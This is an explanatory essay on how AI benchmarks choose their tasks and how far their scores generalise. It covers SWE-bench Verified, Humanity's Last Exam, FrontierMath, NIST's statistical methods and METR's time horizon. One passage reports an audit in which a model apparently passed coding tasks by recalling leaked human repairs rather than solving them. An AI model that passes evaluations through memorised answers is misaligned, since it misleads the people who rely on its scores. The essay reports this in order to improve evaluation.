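Builders then discard tasks that are awkward to use. They usually start with tasks whose results call for judgement, because a computer can't easily grade them. A unit test, for instance, doesn't measure whether another programmer could understand the code. Bean and colleagues found that 81.3% of benchmarks relied at least partly on exact matching, in which an answer counts only if it is identical to the stored one. Discarding tasks that call for judgement probably raises scores wherever systems are worse at open-ended work. There is little evidence for this, because builders seldom have scores for the tasks they couldn't grade.

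Evaluators have reason to leave out long tasks, which take more computing and more of an expert's time to write and check. Systems tend to fail more often as tasks get longer, so dropping long tasks raises scores. Other tasks are left out by accident. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* explains that Epoch AI runs only 484 of the benchmark's 500 tasks, the ones it has validated on its computers. Leaving out the other 16 could raise or lower a score by about three points at most.

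The filter for clear instructions is better documented, because OpenAI applied one to SWE-bench and published the results in *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024). 93 software developers examined 1,699 of the tasks. Three of them reviewed each task independently, and OpenAI removed a task if any one of them reported a serious problem. They flagged 38.3% of the tasks for unclear descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject a valid solution. In all, OpenAI removed 68.3% of the tasks, and 500 of the remaining ones became SWE-bench Verified. The best score of GPT-4o, a leading system in 2024, rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on SWE-bench Verified.

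Part of that rise could have come from an easier mix of tasks. The developers estimated that about 22% of the 1,699 original tasks, or roughly 377, would take a programmer more than an hour. OpenAI kept as many of these long tasks as it could, but only 45 made it into the final 500. About 12% of the long tasks survived, compared with about 32% of all tasks, so filtering for clarity also removed a disproportionate share of long tasks. To check for this effect, OpenAI compared tasks of similar length. Scores still rose within each length band, as one would expect if the developers had removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones.

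SWE-bench Verified surely measures a system's ability to repair a clearly described fault more accurately than the original SWE-bench, since a system should not lose marks for failing to guess a hidden requirement. But the unclear descriptions it excludes came from real people reporting real faults. A firm whose staff write equally vague reports should expect a lower success rate than the SWE-bench Verified score suggests.

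### Keeping the questions that systems fail

Some builders choose tasks by testing AI systems on them first. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti et al., 2025) describes a benchmark of 2,500 academic questions, ranging from algebra to the pronunciation of biblical Hebrew. Nearly 1,000 specialists contributed, attracted partly by $500,000 in prizes. They first had to try each question on several leading systems of the time. A question went forward only if the systems failed it or, for multiple-choice questions, did worse on average than random guessing. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 questions that passed this check, and human reviewers reduced those to the final set.

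The questions were chosen because systems got them wrong, and leading systems then scored between 2.7% and 13.4%. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that the low scores are "partially by design". The scores were still above zero because a system may answer the same question incorrectly on one attempt and correctly on the next.

Suppose that a builder has 1,000 questions. A system has a 90% chance of answering each question in one half correctly, and a 10% chance for each question in the other half, so it would score about 50% overall. The builder runs it once and keeps only the questions it fails. These will be about 50 from the easy half and 450 from the hard half. The system has scored 0% on the 500 questions, because that is how the builder chose them. A second system with the same chance of success on every question should score

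$$\frac{50 \times 0.9 + 450 \times 0.1}{500} = 18\%$$

Anyone comparing 0% with 18% would conclude that the second system is better, although the two are equally able. The first system would also score about 18% if the builder ran it again. If the builder used a stricter filter and kept only questions that the system had failed twice in a row, about 410 would remain, and the system would score about 11% on a third attempt.

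The second system has the same strengths as the first, but other systems may not. Another system might also find half of the 1,000 questions easy, but which half could be unrelated to which questions the first system finds easy. That system would score 50% on the filtered set, because the first system's failures don't predict how it will do.

| System | All 1,000 questions | The 500 kept |
|---|---|---|
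| Filtering system, on the run that decided what to keep | 50% | 0% |
| Filtering system, run again | 50% | 18% |
| Equally able system with the same strengths | 50% | 18% |
| Equally able system with unrelated strengths | 50% | 50% |
| Stronger system, with a 95% chance on the first system's easy half and 50% on its hard half | 72.5% | 54.5% |

A difficulty filter lowers scores, most of all for systems that resemble the ones used to filter the tasks. Benchmark builders reduce this problem by filtering with several different systems, as Phan and colleagues did, but they can't include systems that don't exist yet.

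Phan and colleagues also say that the low scores highlight a significant gap between AI systems and human experts on academic questions. The filter makes this hard to judge, because contributors submitted questions they could answer and the organisers kept the ones that AI systems got wrong. If someone had instead collected questions that AI systems could answer and kept the ones that professors got wrong, the professors would have scored poorly. Phan and colleagues are more careful about progress, warning that small changes in scores near zero are not strong evidence of it.

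### Removing faulty tasks

Some tasks that survive every filter turn out to be broken. FrontierMath is a set of original, mostly unpublished problems that would typically take a specialist mathematician several hours or even days. Epoch AI developed it with funding from OpenAI, which has exclusive access to part of it. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI promised a thorough human review, and the final count was 42% of the original 350 problems. According to the changelog in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, the new version, released that June, corrected 135 problems and dropped 12.

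Errors in an answer key nearly always lower scores, since a system gains from an error only by making the same mistake, so correcting the key should raise scores. Digital Applied's *FrontierMath v2* (2026), a second-hand account on an agency's blog, reports that all scores rose after the corrections and the rankings stayed much the same.

OpenAI had already screened the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, but its *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that many faults remained. OpenAI audited the 138 tasks that its system o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each task, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Most commonly, the tests required details that a correct solution didn't need. One set of tests required a function named `get_annotation`, which the description never mentioned, so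 a working repair that used any other name would fail. Other tests checked for features that the description didn't mention. For instance, one task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests also covered two other faults in the same function.

The 59.4% fault rate applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, which it picked because a strong system had trouble with them. The other 362 were not audited. The faulty tasks, about 82, make up roughly 16% of the full 500. If all of them were unsolvable, a system working only from the task descriptions could not score much above 84%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%.

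The audit also found a problem that raises scores. OpenAI had GPT-5 question three systems from different developers about the tasks, and each could reproduce a human repair or details of a task's description. GPT-5.2 had solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning mentioned a parameter that was missing from the description but appeared in later release notes for the software. A system that remembers the repair can pass an unfair test that a system that has never seen it would probably fail. Faulty tests therefore lower scores while leaked repairs raise them, and an outsider can't tell which had more effect on a particular system.

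Auditing only the failures biases the score upward. Suppose that 10 of the university group's problems have unit tests that reject correct solutions, and another 10 have unit tests that accept wrong ones. The two kinds of fault cancel out in the system's 144 passes. If the group reviews only the 56 failures, it will find the first kind, award 10 more passes and report 77%. If it reviews all 200 problems, it will also remove 10 passes, and the score will remain 72%. OpenAI's audit could not have found overly lenient tests among the tasks that o3 reliably passed. An audit of this kind can show that a benchmark underrates systems on some tasks, but not that it underrates them overall.

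Checking every task by hand is expensive, so *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models* (Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 2026) used an AI system to inspect 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. It reported major faults in 25.7% of them. Leaving out flagged tasks raised average performance by 9.9% on SWE-bench Verified and by 9.6% on Terminal-Bench 2, which tests command-line work, and changed some rankings. The AI system also makes mistakes. Between 58% and 71% of its findings on Terminal-Bench 2 matched repairs that the maintainers had made independently, depending on how strictly one counts matches. Some of the unmatched findings were real faults that the maintainers had missed.

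OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores after its audit and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro. NeuronFeed's *OpenAI finds 30% of SWE-Bench Pro coding tasks contain evaluation flaws* reports that OpenAI has since also found serious problems in about 30% of SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks.

### How much of real work the tasks cover

A benchmark can leave out most of the work that people want done, even if none of its tasks are faulty. To find out what is missing, researchers have matched benchmarks against O\*NET, a US government database of what people do in their jobs. *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) assigns 452 public benchmarks to O\*NET's 41 general work activities. The benchmarks cover 24 of these activities and none of the other 17, which are physical and managerial.

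Even for the covered activities, the number of benchmarks may overstate the coverage. "Assisting and Caring for Others" has 21 benchmarks, but nine are versions of MMLU, an exam on academic subjects. A nurse needs some of that knowledge, but the exam doesn't test whether a system can care for people.

Wang, Vijayvargiya and colleagues (2026), in *How Well Does Agent Development Reflect Real-World Work?*, used GPT-5 to match a sample of tasks from 43 benchmarks to occupations and skills. The benchmarks test agents, which are AI systems that act over many steps. Human annotators checked 90 of the matches and agreed with GPT-5 about 90% of the time. The tasks were heavily concentrated in computing and mathematics, a field that accounts for 7.6% of US employment. The researchers also estimated how much of each field's work is digital, and so might be done by an AI system. They estimated that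 management work was 88% digital, but it supplied only 1.4% of the benchmark tasks. Legal work was 70% digital and supplied 0.3%.

They suggest that builders favour fields where instructions are easy to write and results are easy to verify. That is plausible, though the counts alone cannot prove it. It is unclear how scores would change if the missing work were added. In the records they collected, agents struggled to coordinate with other people, which suggests scores would fall, but the agents handled relatively complex design tasks well. Most other fields had few or no complex tasks, so the records provided little evidence about them.

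A few benchmarks draw on paid work instead. GDPval's 220 tasks in this analysis touch 47.8% of the occupational fields and 58.5% of the skills. SWE-bench has about ten times as many tasks but touches only 13.0% of the fields and 17.1% of the skills. The Remote Labor Index touches 21.7% of the fields with only nine tasks. Professionals write GDPval's tasks privately, and trained reviewers grade the results as a whole, so the benchmark can include work that a computer can't grade. OpenAI describes this approach as resource-intensive. The 220 tasks are also spread over so many kinds of work that each has only a handful, which is too few to conclude much about any one occupation.

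Builders can also plan for coverage from the start. Keren, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *A Matter of TASTE*, do this for agents that use software tools, such as a customer-service agent that searches for flights and changes bookings. Builders of such benchmarks normally write a customer's request and then work out which tools the agent should use, and in what order. The resulting sequences depend on what the writers happened to think of. TASTE reverses the procedure:

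1. A statistical model proposes sequences of tools, and a language model judges whether each could arise in a realistic case. The statistical model learns from these verdicts, for example that nobody changes a reservation after cancelling it.
2. The program groups 2,000 of the proposed sequences by similarity and takes a central one from each group.
3. A language model writes a customer request and the matching database records for each chosen sequence. An agent with partial hints then tries the task, to confirm that it can be solved.
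4. The program makes the task harder. The customer becomes vaguer and less cooperative, and misleading records appear in the database, such as a fully booked flight on the right route.

Keren and colleagues applied the method to τ²-Bench, a customer-service benchmark covering an airline, a shop and a telecoms company. Their version more than doubled the number of distinct tool combinations. Gemini 3 Flash scored between 82% and 94% on the original and between 28% and 61% on the new version. Wider coverage can't account for the whole drop, because the method's last step deliberately made the tasks harder.

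Broad coverage also doesn't ensure that the tasks match what customers ask for. TASTE takes one sequence from each group, so a rare kind of request can count as much as one that arrives every hour. The airline would learn where its agent is weak, but it would need records of real requests to estimate how many customers the agent would fail.

### Why builders still want hard tasks with clear answers

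A task that every system passes or every system fails cannot help to rank them. Keren and colleagues give this as a reason to care about difficulty. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* describes a case in which the difficulty was badly spread. AI systems had reached gold-medal scores at the International Mathematical Olympiad by solving five of its six problems. Those five were no harder than problems that AI systems could already solve, and the sixth was far harder than any they had solved. The scores therefore revealed little about recent progress.

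The 1,000-question example shows how a difficulty filter can help a benchmark builder separate systems. On the full pool, the stronger system leads the first by 22.5 points. On the 500 filtered questions, it scores 54.5%, which is 36.5 points above the 18% from the first system's second run. The filter removed most of the questions that both systems usually answer correctly, so a larger share of the remaining questions can separate them. However, neither filtered score measures how often a system succeeds on the original 1,000 questions.

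There is also a reasonable case for automatic grading. In the audit by Wang, Bianchi and colleagues, 13.2% of mathematics tasks had major faults, compared with 42.2% of tasks on safety and alignment. Mathematics tasks usually have a numerical answer, while many safety tasks depend on a scoring guide or another AI system's judgement. Over half of the faults in the safety benchmarks concerned grading. Replacing exact answers with judgement may make tasks more realistic but grading less reliable.

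Selecting difficult tasks does little harm when the benchmark's builder says what pool they came from and how they were chosen. Adamczewski and Bloom's *FrontierMath Erdős* starts from 652 mathematical problems that were still open in August 2026. Bloom, a mathematician, picked 68 of them for their interest and difficulty. A system must prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check proofs, and may spend up to $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra scored 3%. Because readers know how Bloom chose, they can infer that the other 584 problems are probably easier on average and that the system's success rate on all 652 might well be higher.

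## From the tasks tested to tasks not tested

If Bloom had chosen his 68 Erdős problems at random, readers could have calculated how far GPT-6 Astra's success rate on all 652 was likely to be from 3%. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026), which NIST published in February, shows how to do this kind of calculation for AI benchmarks.

They separate two quantities that a single score can estimate. Benchmark accuracy is the expected share of correct answers on exactly the tasks in the benchmark. Generalized accuracy is the expected share over the population from which the benchmark's tasks supposedly come. If a system has a probability $p_i$ of solving task $i$, the benchmark has $n$ tasks, and Q is the population, then

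$$A_{\text{bench}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} p_i \qquad\qquad A_{\text{gen}} = \mathbb{E}_{i \sim Q}\,[\,p_i\,]$$

A developer checking whether a new version of a system has become worse at a fixed set of tasks needs only benchmark accuracy, which is accuracy on those tasks. Most other readers want generalized accuracy, which extends to tasks not tested. *Validity*, a textbook chapter from Stanford AIMS Lab, says of a benchmark's questions that "we almost never care about those particular items".

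### One score, two margins of error

Suppose an evaluator draws a task at random and runs the system on it once, recording 1 for a success and 0 for a failure. The variance of the result has two parts:

$$\mathrm{Var}(X) = \underbrace{\mathrm{Var}(p_i)}_{\text{between tasks, } \sigma_b^2} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[\,p_i(1-p_i)\,]}_{\text{within tasks, } \sigma_w^2}$$

The between-task part is large when the system finds some tasks much easier than others. The within-task part is large when it sometimes solves a task and sometimes fails the same one. If the evaluator runs each of the $n$ tasks $K$ times, the standard errors of the score are

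$$SE_{\text{bench}} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_w^2}{nK}} \qquad\qquad SE_{\text{gen}} = \sqrt{\frac{\sigma_b^2}{n} + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{nK}}$$

and a 95% margin of error is about twice the standard error. Running the same tasks again reduces only the within-task part.

If a system always solves 180 of a benchmark's 200 tasks and never solves the other 20, its benchmark accuracy is exactly 90%, because every rerun gives the same result. But its generalized accuracy is uncertain, since another 200 tasks from the same population might easily include 15 or 25 that it can't solve. All of the variance (0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09) is between tasks, and with 200 tasks this gives generalized accuracy a margin of error of about 4 points.

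A different system might have a 90% chance of solving every one of the 200 tasks. Its expected score is the same, but its margins of error behave differently:

| System | Runs per task | Margin for benchmark accuracy | Margin for generalized accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always solves 180, never solves 20 | 1 | 0 | 4.2 points |
| Always solves 180, never solves 20 | 10 | 0 | 4.2 points |
| 90% chance on every task | 1 | 4.2 points | 4.2 points |
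| 90% chance on every task | 10 | 1.3 points | 1.3 points |

An evaluator who runs each task once can't tell whether a system fails the same tasks every time. Repeated runs would show this, and therefore whether money for further testing should go on more runs or more tasks.

These margins assume that each task is a separate draw from the population. Many benchmarks contain clusters of related tasks, such as ten questions about one table. Suppose the 200 tasks form 20 families of 10, and that results within a family have a correlation of 0.5. For families of size $m$ with correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average grows by a factor of

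$$1 + (m-1)\rho = 1 + 9 \times 0.5 = 5.5$$

The margin for generalized accuracy grows by the square root of this, from 4.2 points to 9.8. The 200 tasks provide about as much information as 36 unrelated ones would. Adding another 10 tasks to each family lowers the margin only to 9.5 points, while adding the same number of tasks as 20 new families of 10 lowers it to 6.9. SWE-bench Verified may have this problem, since its 500 tasks come from only 12 software projects.

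### What NIST found with 22 systems

Evaluators commonly calculate a standard error by dividing the standard deviation of the question scores by the square root of the number of questions. For the system that always solves the same 180 tasks, this gives a margin of about 4 points, which is right for generalized accuracy but far too wide for benchmark accuracy. NIST warns that this method may make evaluators less confident than they should be about performance on the benchmark itself.

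Keller and colleagues compared ways of estimating the two accuracies, using 22 language models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks), and Global-MMLU Lite (an academic exam in many languages). One method was a generalized linear mixed model, a regression that can estimate each system's ability and each question's difficulty together. It treats the difficulties as draws from a distribution, commonly a bell curve.

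In NIST's comparison on GPQA-Diamond, the mixed model gave similar estimates of generalized accuracy to simpler methods, but with the narrowest margins of error. The extra precision depends on further assumptions about how the data arose, and if those assumptions are wrong, the margins may be too narrow. Mixed models provide some ways to check the assumptions, and these checks can also reveal faults in the benchmark.

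The fitted models also helped explain the scores. Chemistry questions were especially hard for the 22 systems, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard each question was for the systems. The writers may have misjudged difficulty even for people, or different questions may be hard for people and for AI systems. In either case, an evaluator who used the labels to split the benchmark into "easy" and "hard" halves could get two halves that are about equally hard for AI systems.

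Two tasks in BIG-Bench Hard show why it is useful to split the variance. Some of the systems averaged roughly 83% on both "Penguins in a Table", which has word problems about small tables, and "Formal Fallacies", which asks whether arguments are valid. Results varied more from question to question on the table task, while systems changed their answers between attempts at the same question more often on the logic task. Extra runs would therefore do more to make a score precise on the logic task.

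NIST also found that some pairs of systems could differ significantly in benchmark accuracy on GPQA-Diamond but not in generalized accuracy. An invented example shows how. System A always solves 180 of the 200 tasks and system B always solves 172. A is certainly better on this benchmark, by 4 points. Whether it is better on the population depends partly on which tasks each one fails:

- If B fails the same 20 tasks as A and 8 others, the difference in generalized accuracy is 4 points, give or take 2.7. A is probably better.
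- If A and B fail entirely different tasks, the margin is 6.8 points. A solves 28 tasks that B fails, and B solves 20 that A fails, so a new draw of 200 could easily put B ahead.

A leaderboard that lists only 90% and 86% doesn't show which of these cases applies. Readers can work that out if the evaluator publishes the result for each task.

### Generalizability theory

Psychologists faced this problem long before AI researchers did. A student's mark for an essay depends on how well the student writes, but also on the topic and the marker. A school that wants to know how well the student writes hopes the mark would be about the same with another topic and marker. Generalizability theory, which Lee Cronbach and colleagues set out in a 1972 book, is a way to estimate how much of the variation in marks comes from each source. In the theory, the range of topics and markers over which the school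 wants the mark to hold is called the "universe of generalization".

In AI evaluation, the systems take the place of the students, the tasks replace the essay topics, and the harnesses can replace the markers. If we leave out a term for particular combinations of all three, the reliability of the systems' average scores is

$$G = \frac{\sigma_s^2}{\sigma_s^2 + \sigma_{st}^2/n_t + \sigma_{sh}^2/n_h}$$

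Here $\sigma_s^2$ is the variance due to real differences between systems. The terms $\sigma_{st}^2$ and $\sigma_{sh}^2$ measure how much systems' strengths depend on the task and on the harness, respectively. The numbers of tasks and harnesses are $n_t$ and $n_h$. G is 1 when the differences in scores reflect only real differences between systems, and 0 when they reflect none.

Suppose the three variances are 30, 1,000 and 20, in squared percentage points. With 200 tasks and one harness, G is 30/(30 + 5 + 20), or about 0.55. Increasing the benchmark to 2,000 tasks raises G only to 0.59, because more tasks can't remove the error that comes from testing everything in one harness. Running the original 200 tasks in four harnesses raises G to 0.75.

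The same approach can treat whole benchmarks as the units an evaluator samples. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) applied it to five AI systems, each tested on four safety benchmarks in four harnesses. About 59% of the random variance came from the interaction between system and benchmark, so which system looked safer depended heavily on the benchmark. Three alternative analyses gave G values of 0.58, 0.37 and 0.00, and the uncertainty interval for each included zero. With so few systems, this is weak evidence that the scores are unreliable, but it gives little reason to expect the same ranking on a fifth benchmark.

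*Brittlebench* (2026) rewords each task in several ways and separates the variation due to the task's difficulty from the variation due to its wording. With only one wording per task, an evaluator can mistake an awkwardly worded task for a difficult one.

### When nobody drew the tasks at random

Everything so far assumes that the benchmark's tasks, or at least its task families, are a random sample from the population. Most of the benchmarks in Bean and colleagues' review did not use random sampling. The formulas still produce a margin of error for these benchmarks, but it may bear little relation to how wrong the score is.

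Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, give three conditions that together justify an inference from a benchmark score to performance on new tasks. They write in terms of error. The empirical error is the average error on the tasks tested, and the expected error is the average over the distribution from which the tasks come. For tasks marked right or wrong, expected error is one minus generalized accuracy. The conditions are:

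1. Independence from the system. For example, the developer has not trained the system on the tasks.
2. Independent and identical sampling. Each task is a separate draw from one fixed distribution.
3. Sufficient size. There are enough tasks for the average to be close to the expected value.

Freiesleben and Zezulka say that the conditions are sufficient but not strictly necessary. A random sample from a definite population can replace independent draws from the same distribution, and evaluators can reuse test data to some extent if they accept a wider margin of error.

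How large a test set needs to be depends on the question. In a 2017 competition, 160 teams tried to predict outcomes for American teenagers, such as their school grades, from years of survey data. The test set was large enough to show that all of the submissions predicted poorly. It wasn't large enough to identify a winner for school grades, because a different submission came first in more than half of the test sets that researchers created by resampling the data.

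Hand-picking violates the sampling condition because the builders chose each task for a reason, and that reason may affect how likely a system is to solve it. It can also violate independence from the system, even if the system has never seen the tasks. Phan and colleagues kept questions that particular systems had failed, so their choice of tasks depended on those systems. Hand-picking leaves only the size condition unaffected, and meeting that condition doesn't make up for violating the others.

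The university group's score of 72% on 200 problems has a margin of error of about 6 points if the problems are a random sample of short Python tasks. The same system succeeded at only 41% of the payroll firm's repairs, far below the range of 66% to 78%. Testing 20,000 problems of the same kind would shrink the margin to 0.6 points, but the score would be just as poor an estimate of success on the repairs. The firm tested only 100 jobs, so its own estimate has a margin of about 10 points, but that estimate is much more useful to the firm because the jobs were drawn at random from its own backlog.

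Deliberately choosing tasks can greatly change the score on a real benchmark. Asgari, Olsthoorn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating More with Less*, tested ways of choosing a subset of tasks when running them all costs too much. When a language model that rated difficulty selected 100 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, 53.0% of the selected tasks exposed failures, compared with 27.4% when 100 tasks were chosen at random. An evaluator who treated the model's selection as a random sample would report a success rate of 47%, with a margin of error of about 10 points, when the rate for the whole population, here the full benchmark, was about 73%.

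Asgari and colleagues wanted that selection to find failures early, and it worked well for debugging. They also found that deliberately chosen tasks can give an accurate estimate of the overall score if they are chosen for coverage. One method grouped tasks by features such as software project and description length, then took tasks from each group in turn. For GPT 5.2 Codex on SWE-bench Verified, this cut the cost of testing from $225 to $47 and gave an estimate within 0.8 points of the full score. They could check the estimate because they had results for all 500 tasks, whereas the builder of a new benchmark seldom has results for the whole population of tasks it is supposed to represent.

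For the same reason, Freiesleben and Zezulka say that the sampling condition is not directly testable. The history of ImageNet, an influential benchmark for recognising objects in photographs, suggests that people can fail to meet it without noticing, even when they are trying to meet it. Benjamin Recht and colleagues collected new photographs by following the original method as closely as they could. Successful systems did about 11% to 14% worse on the new set, though their rankings hardly changed. Recht and colleagues attributed the drop to subtle differences in how the photographs were collected, rather than to years of tuning systems to the old photographs, because the drop was smaller for newer, more accurate systems.

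Benchmark builders can at least state what they assume when they generalize beyond the tasks tested. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of the cultural values that language models express, estimates its margins of error by repeatedly resampling its 225 scenarios. It states that these margins hold if the scenarios are a representative sample of a broader set, and that they leave out variation due to the wording of prompts.

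### Predicting success from what a task demands

If evaluators can't sample the population of tasks, they can try to describe the tasks well enough to predict which ones a system will solve. If they know that a high jumper can clear two metres, they can predict a failure at three metres, even if the jumper has never tried that height. A record of clearing 85% of past attempts is much less useful without the bar heights. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026) use this comparison in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks* to explain why they measure abilities instead of average scores.

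The underlying method comes from Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, which appeared in *Nature* in 2026. They wrote 18 scoring guides, mostly for abilities and kinds of knowledge, and had a language model use them to rate 16,108 questions from 63 tasks. Ratings run from 0, for no demand, to 5 or above, for a very high demand. They then estimated an ability profile for each of 15 language models from the demand levels at which it began to fail. For example, a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales should fail a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0 on the same scales, because the second demand exceeds the system's ability.

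The ratings also separate difficulty from the volume of work. Ten easy additions marked as a single question are harder to get entirely right than one addition, since any slip counts as failure, but they require no more skill at arithmetic. Zhou and colleagues give volume its own scale so that a system's errors on long questions aren't mistaken for a lack of reasoning ability.

They report that predictions based on these ratings beat predictions from systems trained directly on the text of the questions, especially for new tasks and new benchmarks. In related work, *Beyond Scores* (2026) estimated the detailed abilities of 41 language models on one mathematics benchmark and used them to predict which questions each model would solve on another. Given one question that a model solved and one that it failed, the method gave the solved question the higher chance of success about 77% to 86% of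 the time, on average. Guessing would get 50%, as would any method that gave every new question the same chance, so this baseline is easy to beat. Two mathematics benchmarks are also much more similar to each other than a benchmark is to somebody's job.

Prunty and colleagues assembled 19,535 questions from 22 benchmarks and had GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Flash rate each question's demands on 18 abilities. The two models' ratings differed too much on attention and remembering to do something later, so the researchers dropped both abilities. They merged the other 16 into eight groups because demanding questions tend to require many abilities at once.

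Their statistical model subtracts each demand from the matching ability and combines the resulting margins into a chance of success, which depends on the rule for combining them. Suppose that a system has a language ability of 4 and a planning ability of 2, and a task demands 1 for language and 3 for planning. The margins are +3 and −1. If strengths fully compensate for weaknesses, the model averages the margins to +1, and the chance of success is 73%. If only the lowest margin counts, the chance is 27%. The researchers chose a rule in between, which gives about 42% here (with the model's constant set to zero).

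The researchers tested the method on 20 simulated systems whose abilities they already knew. Its estimates of each system's pattern of strengths and weaknesses had a correlation of 0.92 with the true values. To compare overall levels, they had to assume a common baseline for all the systems, because a strong system on a hard scale can produce the same answers as a weak one on an easy scale. The method put two systems in the right order of suitability for a work activity about 90% of the time with that assumption, and 53% of the time without it, which is little better than chance. The researchers generated the simulated answers from the same statistical model they used to analyse them, so this test can't show that real systems behave as the model assumes.

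The researchers then profiled six real systems and asked 410 employees which abilities mattered for their most important work activities. All six systems were relatively strong in language and factual knowledge and weak in reasoning about objects and actions. Gemini 3.1 Pro ranked as the most suitable system for all 18 work activities, from listening to coding.

These suitability scores don't predict success rates, because employees rated how important planning was to an activity, for example, but not how difficult the planning had to be. A task can depend entirely on planning yet require little skill at it. Prunty and colleagues therefore recommend using the scores to choose what to pilot. They acknowledge that employees may overlook abilities they use automatically, and that AI systems may do a job using different abilities from those a person needs.

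The choice of test questions still matters. An evaluator who uses demand ratings needs benchmark tasks at every level of demand that the work involves, though not in the same proportions as at work. None of the 19,535 questions reached the top level on any of the eight groups of abilities, and few reached the level below. The battery also consisted mainly of text and required little long-term planning or tool use. The payroll firm could rate the demands of its own repairs and compare them with a system's profile. But if the repairs required more planning than almost any question in the battery, the prediction would depend mostly on the assumed shape of the curve, and the firm would have to test the system on some repairs to check that assumption.

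## How the choice of tasks affects METR's time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, measures the difficulty of software tasks by how long they take a skilled person. A system's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the system will succeed half the time. A system with a two-hour horizon should complete about half of the tasks that take a skilled programmer two hours, a larger share of shorter tasks, and a smaller share of longer ones.

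Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, proposed the time horizon because they thought the real-world meaning of benchmark scores was unclear. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* describes researchers, engineers and businesspeople repeatedly posting METR's now-famous chart of time horizons, often to suggest that AI systems may soon replace many office workers.

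A time horizon is based on how long tasks take people, not on how long an AI system can work by itself. METR points out that AI systems usually finish a task much faster than people do. A system with a two-hour horizon fails about half of the tasks that take people two hours, so a firm can't safely hand over every task shorter than the horizon.

### From passes and failures to hours

METR runs a system on each task several times, typically eight, and marks every attempt as a pass or a failure. It then fits a curve relating the system's success rate to the length of the task. METR gives the formula as

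$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

where t is the time the task takes a person, h is the 50% time horizon, and β is a slope that controls how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. The formula simplifies to p = 1/(1 + (t/h)^β), which makes it easy to see what the slope does. The table shows the predicted success rates of two systems that both have a 12-hour horizon.

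| Length of task | Slope of 0.6 | Slope of 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 91% | 96% |
| 1 hour | 82% | 88% |
| 12 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 24 hours | 40% | 36% |
| 48 hours | 30% | 25% |

Rearranging the formula gives the length at which a system should succeed at any other rate. For 80%, it is

$$h_{80} = h\left(\tfrac{1}{4}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

With a 12-hour horizon, a slope of 0.6 gives an 80% horizon of about 1.2 hours, and a slope of 0.8 gives about 2.1 hours. A customer who needs fairly reliable work could therefore give the system with the 0.8 slope tasks nearly twice as long. However, METR calculates the 80% horizon from the fitted horizon and slope rather than measuring it independently. One of the original paper's main authors estimates that measuring a 99% horizon directly would take about 300 highly diverse tasks in each range of task lengths.

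Related tasks provide less information than unrelated ones, so METR groups its tasks into families and gives each task a weight of one divided by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 tasks then counts four times as much as a family of one, instead of 16 times. The fitting procedure finds the h and β that make the weighted results most likely. Until March 2026, the procedure also mistakenly penalized steep slopes, and removing the penalty lowered recent systems' horizons by up to 20%.

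METR calculates a margin of error with a bootstrap, which draws new samples from the data it already has. It draws task families at random, allowing repeats, then tasks within those families, then attempts at those tasks. It fits the curve again each time, and the middle 95% of the resulting horizons form the interval. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an estimate of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, with an interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally.

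Like generalized accuracy, a horizon calculated this way is meant to apply beyond the tasks tested. The bootstrap treats METR's task families as a random sample from a wider set, but it can only redraw families that METR has built. The resulting interval therefore accounts for chance in which of several similar families METR included, but not for kinds of work that METR never turned into tasks.

### What is in the suite

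METR's Time Horizon 1.1 suite, introduced in January 2026, has 228 tasks in about 80 families. The shortest take a person about a second and the longest more than 20 hours. Of these tasks, 66 are very short ones from a set called SWAA, and 157 come from HCAST, which mostly covers software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The other five come from RE-Bench, in which the system has to improve something measurable about a machine learning program. A computer can grade the tasks.

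Few of these tasks are very long. METR (2026) increased the number estimated to take people eight hours or more, but only from 14 to 31. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, relaying a report by the technology site The Decoder, says that just five take 16 hours. When METR tested an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on the suite, it could only put the horizon at "at least 16 hours", with an interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) had already described the suite as nearly saturated.

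METR's researchers mostly write tasks that current AI systems can't do but that systems might manage in a year or two. They don't select tasks by running a system and keeping the ones it fails, as the builders of Humanity's Last Exam did. They also try to make each task equally fair to people and machines. One of the original paper's main authors acknowledges that this way of choosing tasks may still introduce selection bias.

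### The same system on different tasks

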